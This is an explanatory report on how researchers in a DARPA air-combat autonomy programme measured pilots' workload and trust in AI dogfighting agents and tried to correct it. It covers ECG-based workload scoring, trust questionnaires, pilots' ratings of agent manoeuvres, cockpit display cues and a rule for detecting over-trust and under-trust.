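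### From a heartbeat to a workload score

Many workload studies use heart rate, or heart rate variability, which is the variation in the time between beats. The Iowa laboratory uses the whole electrocardiogram (ECG), the electrical trace of each beat. Engler, Schnell and Walwanis (2013), in *Deterministically Nonlinear Dynamical Classification of Cognitive Workload*, explained the method, which works roughly as follows:

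1. Electrodes on the body record the heart's voltage many times a second.
2. The software plots each voltage together with later ones. In the paper's example it takes the voltage now, eight steps later and sixteen steps later, and treats the three numbers as a point in three-dimensional space. As time passes the point traces a loop for each heartbeat, and no two loops are quite the same.
3. It lays a grid over this space, with 30 cells to a side in the example, and notes which cell the point is in at each step.
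4. It counts how often the point moves from each cell to each other cell and divides by the total number of moves. The result is a table of probabilities, which the software adjusts for whether neighbouring paths are spreading apart or coming together.
5. It compares this table with stored tables from people doing tasks of known difficulty, and gives the new recording the workload label of the closest match.

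A made-up grid with only two cells, A and B, shows how the matching works. Suppose that in a stored low-workload recording, 70 percent of the moves stay in A, 15 percent go from A to B and 15 percent go from B to A. In a stored high-workload recording, the figures are 40, 30 and 30. A new recording gives 50, 25 and 25. Its distance from the low-workload table is the square root of 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.10², or 0.24, and its distance from the high-workload table is the square root of 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05², or 0.12. The software labels the new recording high workload because the second distance is smaller.

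To do this in flight, the software keeps a moving window of recent data. It drops the oldest reading or heartbeat, adds new data and classifies the window again. The score could therefore update with every heartbeat, but each update depends on the whole window, and Engler and colleagues don't give the window's length. As with the cross-check ratio, a score based on a long window would be slow to show a sudden change in the fight.

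The score is based on which earlier recording the current one most resembles, not on a direct measurement of mental effort. The workload levels assigned to the earlier recordings came from people's ratings on the Bedford scale, a ten-point scale developed for aircrew. The "objective" measure therefore depends on subjective ratings, even though pilots don't have to give any in flight.

### How well the scores matched the work

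Engler and colleagues tested the method on five people at a desk. For three days, each person did four versions of a NASA computer test that combines monitoring gauges, managing resources and tracking a target with a joystick. The researchers built their stored tables from the first day and labelled each version with the group's average rating, from 3.6 for the easiest to 6.6 for the hardest. They then classified the recordings from the other two days.

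Using only the heart signal, the software picked the right version for 19 of the 20 recordings on the second day and 18 of 20 on the third. Guessing would have got about five right each day. Two of the three errors confused the two easiest versions, and the third confused the two hardest.

These results are weaker evidence of how the software would perform with a new pilot in a jet. The same five people supplied both the stored recordings and the test recordings, so the software never had to classify someone new. Each person also did the four versions in the same order every day. If a person's heart settles during a session, the software could learn the order rather than the difficulty. The two versions that people rated hardest were the ones with a jittery joystick, which probably also took more hand movement.

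The laboratory later used the method in an L-29 jet. Hoke, Reuter and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual-Cognitive & Physiological Assessment of Training Effectiveness*, put ten private pilots, each with 100 to 300 flying hours, in the back seat. The pilots flew three manoeuvres of increasing difficulty, with and without a second task of tracking four moving balls among eight on a screen. They did this first on the ground, using the jet as a simulator, and then in the air.

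Hoke and colleagues had each pilot fly for about a minute without the ball task to establish baseline readings. Before every manoeuvre, the safety pilot took the controls and the participant sat for 30 seconds with eyes closed, because emotions from a hard task, a surprise or a long wait for traffic might still have affected the heart signal. It is not public whether the ACE flights allowed similar rests, which researchers could schedule before each vignette but not during a dogfight.

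The workload scores were consistently higher than the pilots' own ratings. Hoke and colleagues suggest that the pilots misjudged how they were doing, or were too overloaded to choose a rating well. The pilots did show signs of overload, since the speed at which they could track the balls fell by about 97 percent when they were also flying. But the software may instead have scored too high in a moving jet. A constant error would have little effect on a comparison between two vignettes, but it would matter in a cockpit system that acts whenever the score passes a fixed limit.

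The researchers conclude that the physiological method could distinguish the simulator from the jet and easy manoeuvres from hard ones. Their table of significance tests covers the pilots' ratings, flying errors and gaze, but not the heart-based score. Pilots did track the balls less well in the air than on the ground and rated their workload higher, which supports the idea that real flight was more demanding. But live flight also adds motion and excitement, so a higher heart signal in the jet may reflect these as much as mental work.

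### Other causes of a racing heart

Hard turns change a pilot's heartbeat regardless of what the pilot is thinking. In a level turn, the force on the pilot is 1 ÷ cos(bank angle) times normal weight, so a 45-degree bank, the steepest that Hoke and colleagues prescribed, produces only 1.4 g, while the L-29 can pull up to 8 g. At high g, blood drains towards the legs and the heart beats faster to keep the brain supplied. Pilots tense their legs and abdomen and breathe in short, forced bursts to counter this. The breathing alters the time between beats, and the tensed muscles produce electrical signals that the electrodes can pick up. A method that uses the whole ECG trace has more information than one that counts beats, but is more easily affected by this kind of interference.

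Heat, motion sickness and excitement also affect the heart. The evaluation pilots were especially likely to feel sick because they were looking down at a mission display while someone else flew the aircraft through sharp maneuvers.

Researchers can't simply average out the effect of hard turns on heart rate over many vignettes, because those turns don't happen at random. In a dogfight, the hardest turns tend to come when the agent is attacking or escaping, which is also when a pilot has most reason to question its competence. A jump in heart rate at that moment could come from the turn, the pilot's doubts or both.

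*Physiological and Subjective Responses of Pilots during Advanced Air Mobility Flight Testing* (Monk, Fettrow and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence from real flight with automation. In each encounter of this NASA experiment, a helicopter met another aircraft on a conflicting path, and either the research pilot or the automation steered clear. The pilot then rated workload and roughness. Heart rate rose by about 5 beats a minute over encounters that pilots rated rough and fell by about 1.5 over smooth ones, a significant difference of nearly 7 beats. The correlation between heart rate and rated workload was only 0.09.

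Pilots also found the ride rougher when the automation manoeuvred without asking permission, rating its roughness 5.8 out of 10 on average, against 4.0 when they flew the manoeuvre themselves. If an ACE agent flew more abruptly than a human, the rougher ride alone could have raised the pilot's heart rate. Monk and colleagues did not find that heart rate differed significantly with the level of automation, so their data don't show that automation raises heart rate by making the ride rougher. They had only a couple of pilots, whose workload ratings all fell between 3 and 7, and such a narrow range makes any correlation harder to find. They also averaged over periods of more than two minutes, which may have hidden stressful moments lasting 15 seconds.

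A motion simulator gave somewhat better results. In *Real-Time Neurophysiological and Subjective Indices of Cognitive Engagement in High-Speed Flight* (D'Alessandro, Mackie and colleagues, 2024), six experienced Army helicopter pilots repeatedly flew two demanding missions and rated their workload every 30 seconds. Heart rate variability, calculated over a rolling 60 seconds, tended to fall during difficult low-level flying, as the researchers expected. It was moderately repeatable from flight to flight, at 0.65 and 0.62 for the two missions, where 1 is perfect. The pilots' ratings were more repeatable, at 0.85 and 0.74.

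The average correlations between variability and ratings were in the expected direction but weak, at –0.23 and –0.18. D'Alessandro and colleagues call neither significant, although their 95 percent interval for the first, –0.43 to –0.04, excludes zero. They also found large differences between pilots and concluded that each pilot needs a personal baseline.

That conclusion conflicts with Engler and colleagues' argument that stored recordings from a group make individual models unnecessary. The two studies used different measures, and the full ECG trace may contain information that heart rate variability misses. Engler and colleagues claim that their method is far more accurate than heart rate variability, but their case study includes no variability results for comparison. Until someone tests the method on pilots with no earlier recordings, it seems safer to assume that personal baselines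 are needed.

### Why workload cannot identify trust

Suppose that the estimate of workload were perfect. It would still leave open whether the effort was going into watching the agent or into the mission commander task, which is demanding whatever the pilot thinks of the agent. All four combinations of workload and trust can easily arise:

| | High trust in the agent | Low trust in the agent |
|---|---|---|
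| **High workload** | Several drones need targets at once. The pilot leaves the dogfight to the agent and works flat out on the mission. | The pilot tries to assign the same targets while checking every turn the agent makes. |
| **Low workload** | The mission is quiet and the agent is doing well. The pilot has little to do. | The mission is quiet, so the pilot has plenty of time to keep an eye on an agent he or she doubts. |

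A system that inferred distrust from high workload and trust from low workload would misjudge the pilots in the top left and bottom right, respectively.

High workload can still be weak evidence of distrust. Suppose, with invented figures, that distrustful pilots have high workload 70 percent of the time and trusting pilots 50 percent of the time, because the mission is often busy. If the two groups are equally common, a high reading raises the probability that a pilot is distrustful from 50 percent to 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.50), or 58 percent. That increase is too small to justify changing the information a pilot gets during a fight.

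Errors in the two inferences also compound. If a heart signal has a correlation of 0.6 with workload, workload has a correlation of −0.6 with trust, and the signal is related to trust only through workload, then the signal's correlation with trust is 0.6 × −0.6, or −0.36, and it accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in trust. Both assumed correlations are strong by the standards of the helicopter studies.

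The heart signal might be more directly connected to trust, however. Hoke and colleagues write that the ECG responds strongly to changes in the limbic system, a part of the brain closely involved in emotion. A pilot who is afraid of what the agent will do next may have a racing heart without much mental work. That would be useful for measuring trust, since fear of the agent is closer to distrust than high workload is. But "workload" would then be the wrong name for the score, and the pilot might equally be afraid of the opponent or of hitting the ground.

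Before researchers can infer trust from workload, they need to know how much of a pilot's workload comes from the phase of the fight, which is the question Thompson's thesis addresses. Thompson planned to use the answer to understand trust, since a pilot can take on other jobs only if workload stays at a suitable level. If workload always rose when the opponent got close, for instance, or rose with the number of jobs in the cockpit, researchers would need to subtract those effects before attributing any of the rise to distrust.

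The public abstract mentions results on these factors but doesn't include them or the number of participants. It also doesn't mention ACE or identify the flights that supplied the data. Thompson finished in autumn 2022, while the Iowa laboratory was doing its ACE research, and the thesis describes a setup very similar to ACE's. A connection is therefore plausible, but the public record doesn't establish one.

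Smith and Schnell later found that an attention aid lowered workload and raised trust. This fits the idea that trust rises as workload falls, but an aid that saves pilots from deciding where to look could lower workload regardless of their trust.

Gaze can help show what is occupying a busy pilot, but it also changes with the manoeuvre. Monk and colleagues found that pilots looked out of the window more as the helicopter banked more steeply, with a correlation of 0.49, probably to keep track of which way was up. A hard turn could therefore raise both heart rate and time spent looking outside, even in a pilot who trusts the agent completely.

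### Flights that would separate the causes

The most useful control would keep the flying the same and change only what the pilot believes about the agent. The Iowa arrangement suits this well, because a safety pilot can fly nearly the same sequence of turns twice. The researchers could tell the pilot before one run that the agent has a good record and before the other that it has a poor one, with half the pilots hearing the descriptions in the opposite order. The g forces and the ride would be about the same, so a consistent difference in workload would have to come from the pilot's opinion of the agent. Using a worse agent for one run would not work, because it would also fly differently.

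The researchers would need to vary the mission task separately. Suppose the average workload scores came out like this:

| | Agent described as good | Agent described as poor |
|---|---|---|
| **Quiet mission** | 3 | 4 |
| **Busy mission** | 6 | 7 |

Here the busy mission adds three points and the poor description adds one. If the researchers had tested only the quiet mission with the good description and the busy mission with the poor description, they would have seen a rise from 3 to 7 and might have attributed all four points to distrust.

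A third kind of run would measure the body's response to the manoeuvres alone. The pilot would sit through the same turns with no mission task and no agent to judge, knowing that the safety pilot was in charge. Subtracting this response from those in the other runs would be inexact, since g forces and mental effort may interact, but it would show whether the physical effect was large enough to hide a one-point difference.

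Some of the other controls need little new equipment. CATS already records the aircraft's movements alongside the heart signal, so researchers could compare only moments with similar g forces. The Edwards team's wrist sensors could help to identify physical movement, a thermometer would measure cockpit heat, and pilots could rate their nausea after each run. To test the software, researchers could leave one pilot's recordings out of the stored set, classify that pilot's flights using everyone else's recordings, and repeat this for each pilot.

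## Asking pilots how they judged the autonomy

Takeovers, glances and heart signals can have causes other than trust, so ACE's researchers also asked the pilots how they judged the autonomy. SoarTech says it assesses trust by combining questionnaires and interviews with measures of performance, behaviour and bodily responses.

### What a trust questionnaire contains

Researchers who study trust in automation often use a twelve-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate each statement from 1 to 7. Seven statements express trust, for example that the system is reliable, and five express distrust, for example that it may do something harmful. Researchers reverse the distrust ratings by subtracting each from 8, then add up all twelve ratings to get a score between 12 and 84.

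Two very different pilots can get the same total, as these invented ratings show:

| | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trust items, total | 35 | 45 |
| Five distrust items, total as rated | 15 | 25 |
| Five distrust items, total after reversal | 25 | 15 |
| **Overall score** | **60** | **60** |

Pilot A is mildly positive about the agent. Pilot B both admires it and is wary of it, perhaps because it fights very well but flies close to the ground.

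The single score makes sense only if distrust is the absence of trust, as Jian and colleagues believed. *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 503 completed questionnaires from 91 people in six US Army experiments. It found that trust and distrust were two related factors, as an earlier study had. Six of the seven trust items correlated at 0.77 to 0.90 with one another, but only 0.25 to 0.54 with the reversed distrust items. The researchers discarded about a sixth of the questionnaires because people had given the same answer to all twelve items, contradicted themselves or finished in under six seconds.

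Some researchers use fewer items. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024), people worked with a search program and then rated three statements adapted from the Jian scale, about whether they were familiar with the program's strategy, whether it was reliable and whether they trusted it. Only the last counted as the measure of trust. The distinction would also matter in a dogfight, because a pilot may distrust an agent precisely because they know how it fights.

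Highland and colleagues don't list the Jian scale among their references, so they may well have used something else to check their flight indicators. The rise in trust that Smith and Schnell found is hard to judge because their abstract doesn't give the scale or the scores.

### When pilots answer, and why researchers still ask

Some questionnaires measure a person's general willingness to trust automation, and others measure trust in a system they have just used. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 Army aviators both kinds. The aviators completed a six-item questionnaire on their general attitude before they started, then the twelve-item Jian scale after each of four five-minute trials on a flight-task simulator. Those who were more trusting of automation in general also reported more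 trust in the simulator's automation. Researchers who measure trust only after a flight can therefore mistake a pilot's long-standing attitude for a judgment of the agent.

Repeated questionnaires can show when an opinion changed. An Army team that studied soldiers' trust in armed drones surveyed one platoon before and after training, after platoon-level missions and after company-level missions. The natural time to question an ACE pilot is between dogfights. By then the pilot knows who won, which may affect how the pilot remembers moments when the result was still in doubt.

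Despite these weaknesses, researchers check objective measures against ratings because trust is an attitude, and only the pilot has direct access to it. Ranes and colleagues left bodily signals out of their analysis of trust, reasoning that these reflect arousal, which is closer to stress. SoarTech collects data with experts to train a machine-learning model of how trust changes. The model can learn this only if some of the data indicates how much the person trusted the system.

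However, a measure of trust may not predict what people do. In the study by Ranes and colleagues, neither questionnaire predicted how much the aviators used the automation.

### Rating the agent's manoeuvres

Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, and six co-authors, including Highland and Schnell, asked pilots to judge what the agent did. They reported the study in *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (2024), first published online in October 2022. DARPA helped fund the work.

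Six students at the Air Force Test Pilot School took part. The "Blue agent" in their dogfights was a human pilot who followed an agent's directions. ACE simulated autonomy the same way in its other trust flights. Blue fought a "Red agent" set to low, medium or high difficulty. The researchers wrote a new scale to measure how appropriate Blue's behaviour seemed during each dogfight, and the ratings varied with Red's difficulty.

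The public abstract does not give the scale's items, the scores at each level, the statistical test or the direction of the effect. Ratings may have fallen as Red got better, since a strong opponent can force an agent into positions with no good way out. They could also have risen if Blue turned as hard as it could in every fight, which pilots might have found reckless against a weak opponent but right against a strong one. Developers would need to improve the agent's defence if ratings fell, or train it to fly less aggressively against weak opponents if they rose.

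Pilots may also have rated the result of the fight instead of the agent's behaviour. An agent that wins looks competent, and Blue presumably won more easily against the low-difficulty Red. The experiment with the search program varied the program's strategy (working along the rows, wandering at random or going straight to each target) separately from the share of targets that it reported finding. ACE's researchers could similarly have separated behaviour from result by showing pilots some fights that the agent won after a poor turn and others that it lost after a good one. If pilots rated the good turns higher even when the agent lost, the scale would be measuring appropriateness.

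### Why an appropriate manoeuvre may not earn trust

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) defines trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to someone or something else. When pilots rate how appropriate the agent's behavior is, they judge what it has just done, but to trust the agent they have to accept what it will do next, even while they are looking at something else.

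A pilot can approve of an agent's manoeuvre without trusting the agent to fly unsupervised. Suppose an opponent closes from behind too fast to stay there, and the agent climbs steeply, lets the opponent go by and drops in behind. The evaluation pilot would have done the same and gives the manoeuvre full marks. But the pilot still wouldn't leave the agent unsupervised, because in an earlier fight it chased an opponent towards the ground and pulled out late, and the pilot doesn't know why. An agent that flies nine fights well but would hit the ground in the tenth could still have a high average rating for appropriateness, even though nobody should trust it to fly alone.

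Conversely, a pilot may mark down an untidy turn but keep assigning targets to drones because the agent has recovered from many similar turns.

Interviews with 15 test pilots who flew a different kind of automation provide a real example of a similar split, between approving of a system and expecting to depend on it. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and hands control back to the pilot. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) reports that a number of the pilots thought the system would help their colleagues but didn't expect to need it themselves.

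Appropriate behaviour can still help to build trust. In the same interviews, the pilots' main reason for trusting Auto-GCAS was that it did not step in unnecessarily. They accepted a rescue if it used much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre and came early enough to work, but not so early that it interfered. It also helped that the system levels the wings and pulls up at 5 g, as pilots learn to do. The engineers had worked out the timing by having pilots fly towards the ground, pull up when they felt they had to and rate their anxiety. The system acts when 1.5 seconds remain to avoid a crash.

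An appropriateness scale may also suit simulated autonomy better than a trust scale. The agent itself chose the manoeuvres in the ACE flights, so pilots could fairly judge its choices. But trust requires vulnerability, and having a human at the controls removed much of it.

### How far six pilots' ratings can go

Six pilots can be enough to show that ratings change with the situation, if the pilots agree. Three difficulty levels can be ranked in six orders. If difficulty made no difference and nobody gave tied ratings, all six pilots would produce the same order only once in 7,776 experiments, and at least five would agree about once in 250. The small sample is therefore no reason to dismiss the finding of Lyons and colleagues. The finding is also useful, because if the agent got the same score in every fight, the ratings could not help anyone tell when it was struggling.

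Such a result would be much weaker evidence about pilots in general. Suppose all six rated the agent lower against the hardest opponent. Even if only 61 percent of fighter pilots would do so, all six pilots in a random sample would do so about one time in twenty. These six were also not a random sample, since they all came from one test pilot school.

Six people are also far too few to show that the items on a scale measure one thing. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe problems their Army team had with its own trust survey. The team thought that general scales such as Jian's missed what is special about trusting a weapon in battle, so with advice from experienced soldiers it wrote questions comparing an AI with a "battle buddy" on jobs such as giving covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties. Answers from three events involving 67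 soldiers fell into four groups, one of which made little sense because positively worded questions about trust counted against it. The team concluded that the survey might not be a clear measure of trust, and suspected that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

Experts had helped write those questions, yet the problem appeared only in the analysis. The appropriateness scale could have a similar fault that answers from six pilots would never reveal. Lyons and colleagues don't present it as a general scale, and they advise others to develop measures that suit their own technology and setting. Researchers who do this can't compare scores across projects, so it would make sense for them to use a general trust scale alongside a custom one.

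### Test pilots as judges

Test pilots' training in evaluating aircraft probably affects their ratings. The Auto-GCAS pilots told Koltai and colleagues that healthy scepticism was an integral part of that training. Eleven of them plotted their trust in the system against its capability, once for when they first encountered it and once for the time of the study. Most initially trusted it less than its capability warranted, and by the time of the study their trust was close to matching its capability but still slightly too low.

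Because the pilots supplied both values, the graph can't establish that their trust was well calibrated with a margin for safety. A pilot who overestimated the system's abilities and trusted it accordingly would also have marked a point near the line. The graph does show that the pilots thought of themselves as slightly sceptical, as pilots are expected to be.

Other influences push ratings upwards. The 15 pilots had worked with Auto-GCAS for a median of two and a half years, and Koltai and colleagues warn that this may have made them too positive. Some said their high opinion of its engineers had made them trust the system more before they ever flew with it. Most were comfortable with letting it do the whole job and inform them afterwards, which is level 7 on a ten-level scale of automation. Scepticism from training and loyalty to a project may partly cancel out. The students who rated ACE's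 agent would have had less reason for loyalty if they encountered it only in the experiment.

There's a good case that trained evaluators were still the right judges at this stage. An experimental agent will do strange things, and developers need someone who can tell a bad decision from bad luck and explain the difference. In PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, Lyons urged researchers to test ideas in realistic settings and, wherever possible, on people who are not students. He presumably meant university students, not those at the Test Pilot School, who are already experienced military aviators.

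What happened when Auto-GCAS reached ordinary squadrons supports this case only in part. In Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, a set of slides on his laboratory's work, he summarises three yearly surveys of F-16 pilots:

| | Pilots surveyed | Trust in Auto-GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| **Year 1** | 142 | Highly variable, moderate at best |
| **Year 2** | 100 | Moderate to high |
| **Year 3** | 77 | Very high and universal |

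The squadron pilots came to trust the system, which suggests that the test pilots had judged its manoeuvres well. But opinion was much more mixed in the first year, even though the test pilots' good reputation helped. Many squadron pilots knew little about the system, and early errors made them unsure of it. Stories of pilots it had saved, particularly a video of a student's rescue, did a lot to change their minds, and test pilots' ratings of manoeuvres can't predict that kind of effect.

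Engineers had worked with test pilots to set the system's timing so that it wouldn't be a nuisance, but by the second year Lyons noted growing concern among squadron pilots about a new kind of nuisance. In the third year, a fix was on the way. For ACE, test pilots' ratings are therefore better evidence of whether an agent's manoeuvres are sound than of whether a squadron would leave it switched on.

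## Displays and alerts designed to correct pilots' trust

Knowing that a pilot trusts the autonomy too much is of little use unless somebody can correct it during the fight. ACE's researchers made two attempts that are public. SoarTech built a simulated cockpit that showed pilots how the autonomy was performing. Later, Smith and Schnell had pilots fly with and without a system meant to correct how they divided their attention.

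### SoarTech's virtual cockpit

In the first phase of ACE, SoarTech measured and modelled pilots' trust and tested an interface that communicated the AI's trustworthiness to them, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021). SoarTech used TrustMATE, its own technology for trust research. The pilot wore an HTC Vive Pro Eye, a commercial virtual-reality headset with eye tracking, and saw a cockpit that SoarTech had built in Unity, a video-game engine.

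Taylor describes two ways to respond when a user trusts an AI too much or too little, which are to change what the user sees or to change how the AI behaves. SoarTech changed what the user sees, probably its only practical choice because other contractors supplied the agents. Making an agent fly more cautiously to reassure its pilot might also have caused it to lose more fights.

The designers interviewed pilots, read earlier research and looked at existing fighter displays. The interviews pointed to safety, performance and the state of the fight, along with how each was changing. SoarTech made one cue for each:

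- **The situation indicator** had the letters O, N and D, for offensive, neutral and defensive. A pointer marked the present state and the trend. An aircraft is offensive when it is working towards a shot at its opponent, and defensive when the opponent is working towards a shot at it. The autonomy itself supplied this judgement.
- **The win estimate** was a number. "W30: 75" meant a 75 percent chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. It came from a separate assessor, which would judge the agent by its past performance in similar situations.
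- **The manoeuvre warning** gave the direction and strength of a movement that the agent was going to make some seconds later. It slid around the display to show the direction and came with tones. A voice added a warning if the predicted g force passed a threshold.

SoarTech overlaid these cues on the usual heading, speed and altitude in a simulated head-mounted display, so they stayed in view wherever the pilot's head turned. A ring was orange while the autonomy was flying and green while the pilot was. Taylor notes that there was little room to add anything else.

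Putting the cues in the pilot's view outside lets the pilot keep track of the agent while working on the mission, but it also makes gaze harder to interpret. In an ordinary cockpit, a pilot who looks outside is watching the fight. Here, an eye tracker would report nearly the same direction whether the pilot was reading the win estimate or looking through it at the opponent.

### What the pilots thought of the cues

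Pilots considered the situation indicator useful, although some asked to see it only when the aircraft was defensive. Its weakness is that it relied on the agent's own assessment of the fight. An agent that fails to detect a threat may report that it is offensive while the opponent is getting behind it, and the display would then raise the pilot's trust when it is least warranted.

The win estimate avoids this problem because an outside assessor computes it, but that assessor may not have information about the agent's plans. Taylor concludes that a reliable estimate would probably have to combine the agent's assessment of itself with the outside one. If the two differed widely, that might be a good reason to tell the pilot to look up.

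An accurate win estimate can also mislead pilots. Many 30-second periods in a dogfight end with neither side having won, so a low estimate does not necessarily mean the agent is likely to lose. If the agent had a 10 percent chance of winning, the display would read "W30: 10" whether its chance of losing was 5 percent or 80 percent. A pilot would need the situation indicator, or an estimate of the chance of losing, to distinguish between these cases.

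SoarTech learned least about the manoeuvre warning, which was not fully working when pilots evaluated it. Taylor expected it to be more useful in real flight, where a pilot reading a mission display needs time to brace for the g-forces of a hard turn, than in a headset on the ground, where there are no such forces. The warning might also protect trust in a good agent, since a pilot who expects a violent turn has less reason to think that something has gone wrong.

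The agents revised their assessments several times a second, faster than a person could use them, which was a problem for all the cues. Taylor concluded that the display must slow the changes to the speed of human perception, though the slides don't specify how. Averaging is the obvious method, but it makes the display lag. If the estimate falls instantly from 75 to 35, a display that averages the last three seconds takes about two seconds to drop below 50. With a ten-second average, it takes more than six seconds, and by then the opponent may have fired.

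Taylor also warns that the interface could damage trust even when the autonomy performs well. For example, an indicator that flickers between O and D while the agent is winning a fight would reduce pilots' trust in it. Tests of the cues therefore need to include good agents as well as bad ones.

The findings are pilots' opinions of a prototype. Taylor doesn't say how many pilots there were or compare their trust with and without the cues. In November 2021, Halldale reported that "the next step" was still to compare pilots' trust with what the autonomy could do and calibrate it accordingly. It also reported that SoarTech would take its work into a project for the Air Force Research Laboratory. SoarTech now advertises TrustMATE as "a complete human-AI trust calibration solution" and lists dogfighting among its proven uses, but nothing public from ACE shows the product correcting a pilot's trust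 during a fight.

### Constant information or occasional warnings

Some pilots wanted the situation indicator only when they were defensive. Research is divided on whether constant displays or timely warnings are better at correcting trust. Taylor cites McGuirl and Sarter, who found in 2006 that a continually updated display of a system's confidence calibrated trust better than information about its overall reliability. The slides also cite an experiment in which constant information did little and warnings given at the right moment did more.

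That experiment comes from *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020). Participants used their own computers to fly a simulated drone along a road and check it for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could either let the drone inspect the road or inspect a photograph themselves. The instructions gave 75 percent as the average success rate for manual inspection. The drone was right 90 percent of the time in good weather, but after six checkpoints a thunderstorm began and its reliability fell to 50 percent.

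An indicator on the screen always showed how reliable the drone was at that moment. One group had only this. For the other four groups, the program added a cue whenever it detected over-trust. The 116 people who got far enough to count chose to inspect by hand this often:

| Added cue | Good weather | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 15% | 22% |
| **Red warning triangle** | 11% | 37% |
| **Falling tone** | 20% | 42% |
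| **Drone with cartoon eyes** | 20% | 37% |
| **Written message** | 17% | 63% |

The people without an added cue mostly kept using the drone after it had become no better than chance, even though the indicator showed this and they could hear the thunder. Their increase from 15 to 22 percent was not statistically significant. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", had by far the largest effect.

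When Okamura and Yamada compared the groups with one another during the storm, only the written message did significantly better than no cue. Taylor therefore overstates the result in saying that any kind of cue improved calibration over having none, although all four groups with cues did inspect by hand significantly more in the storm than before it. All five groups became worse at telling potholes from sound road once the storm began, but the group with the written message was significantly better at it than the group without cues. The written-message group also got 72 percent of its inspections right during the storm, against 60 percent for the group without cues, though accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups.

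Okamura and Yamada suspect that the message worked because it mentioned a choice, which helped people go from noticing a problem to acting on it. SoarTech's letter D, by contrast, describes the fight and leaves the pilot to work out what to do. A cockpit message such as "consider taking over" would be clearer, but it would also do more harm when the estimate behind it was wrong.

The dispute may be smaller than it looks, because Okamura and Yamada think people given only the indicator might have learned to act on it in a longer experiment, and military pilots would train with a display before depending on it. A separate argument for showing less is that continually monitoring such information can add to a person's workload, as *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* points out, and a mission commander has little attention to spare.

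A cue shown only when the aircraft is defensive can warn a pilot who trusts a losing agent, but it doesn't help one who is about to take the controls from a winning agent. Okamura and Yamada tested only over-trust, so their experiment doesn't show whether occasional cues can correct under-trust. Correcting under-trust mattered more to DARPA, which wanted above all to raise pilots' trust.

### When the rule would step in

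To give warnings only when they're needed, a system has to decide when trust is wrong. SoarTech's three-probability rule does this by comparing the agent's chance (P_auto), the pilot's chance by hand (P_man) and the pilot's estimate of the agent's chance (P_trust):

- over-trust: P_trust > P_man and P_man > P_auto
- under-trust: P_trust < P_man and P_man < P_auto.

Both halves of a line must be true. These three invented cases show what the rule catches:

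| | P_auto | P_man | P_trust | Pilot's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case A** | 45% | 50% | 55% | Leaves the agent on | Over-trust |
| **Case B** | 75% | 50% | 40% | Takes over | Under-trust |
| **Case C** | 65% | 50% | 90% | Leaves the agent on | No error |

In case A, the system would warn the pilot, because 55 is more than 50 and 50 is more than 45. In case B, it would encourage the pilot to leave the agent alone, because 40 is less than 50 and 50 is less than 75. In case C, the pilot misjudges the agent by 25 percentage points, but the agent is still the better choice. The system stays silent because 50 is not more than 65, which makes the second half of the over-trust condition false.

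The pilot in case A, by contrast, is wrong by only ten points and gets a warning, because the pilot's estimate and the correct figure fall on opposite sides of the pilot's own chance of winning. Obeying the warning would raise the chance of winning from 45 to 50 percent, but the pilot would have to drop the mission. In case B, the wrong choice lowers the chance of winning by 25 points. A cockpit system would probably need to require a minimum gain before interrupting a pilot, but the rule has no such minimum.

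Taylor's inequalities also leave out a distinction that Okamura and Yamada consider important. In their paper, the first half of each line compares P_trust with the user's *own estimate* of his or her ability, and only the second half uses the actual ability. Taylor's wording keeps the user's estimate, but the inequality beside it has the same P_man in both halves.

The difference matters when a pilot is overconfident. Suppose the agent would win 60 percent of the time, and the pilot knows this. The pilot would win only 50 percent of the time by hand but believes the figure is 70, and so takes over. Under Okamura and Yamada's version, this is under-trust, because the pilot believes the agent is the worse flyer (60 against 70) when it is actually the better one (60 against 50). Taylor's version compares 60 with 50, so it doesn't count this as a problem, even though the pilot has taken over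 from a better flyer. Displaying the agent's estimated chance of winning wouldn't help either, because the pilot already knows it and needs to see his or her own record instead.

### Why the probabilities are hard to obtain

Okamura and Yamada knew P_auto because they set it themselves. In a dogfight, someone must estimate it from the agent's record in similar positions, matching distance, speed, height, the relative angles of the two aircraft and the opponent's skill. Every condition reduces the number of past fights that match. An agent that won 15 of 20 matching fights has a record of 75 percent, but its true chance of winning could easily be anything from about 53 to 89 percent. With 225 wins in 300 fights, the range narrows to roughly 70 to 80 percent. Simulators can produce thousands of fights, but only against simulated opponents, and a real opponent may fight differently.

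The rule requires an estimate of P_man as well as P_auto. Okamura and Yamada suggest estimating P_man from the conditions of the task or from trial runs, and fighter pilots fly plenty of practice fights. But pilots in practice follow the fight from the beginning, whereas a mission commander has to look up from a screen, find the opponent and work out who has the advantage before starting to fly. Someone who would win 60 percent of the time after following the whole fight might win only 45 percent after such a handover. If the agent's chance of winning is 50 percent, the pilot should take over according to the first figure but not according to the second.

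It also isn't obvious what should count as winning, because a pilot who takes over may save the aircraft but lose control of several drones. Okamura and Yamada propose accounting for a competing task by multiplying P_man by a coefficient, γ, which is below 1 if the person would rather continue the other task. If P_man is 60 percent and γ is 0.75, the adjusted figure is 45 percent. An agent with a 50 percent chance is then the better choice, and leaving it on no longer counts as over-trust. They suggest estimating γ through experiments in which people do two tasks at once, as pilots had to in ACE's dual operational task. No public ACE result includes a value for γ.

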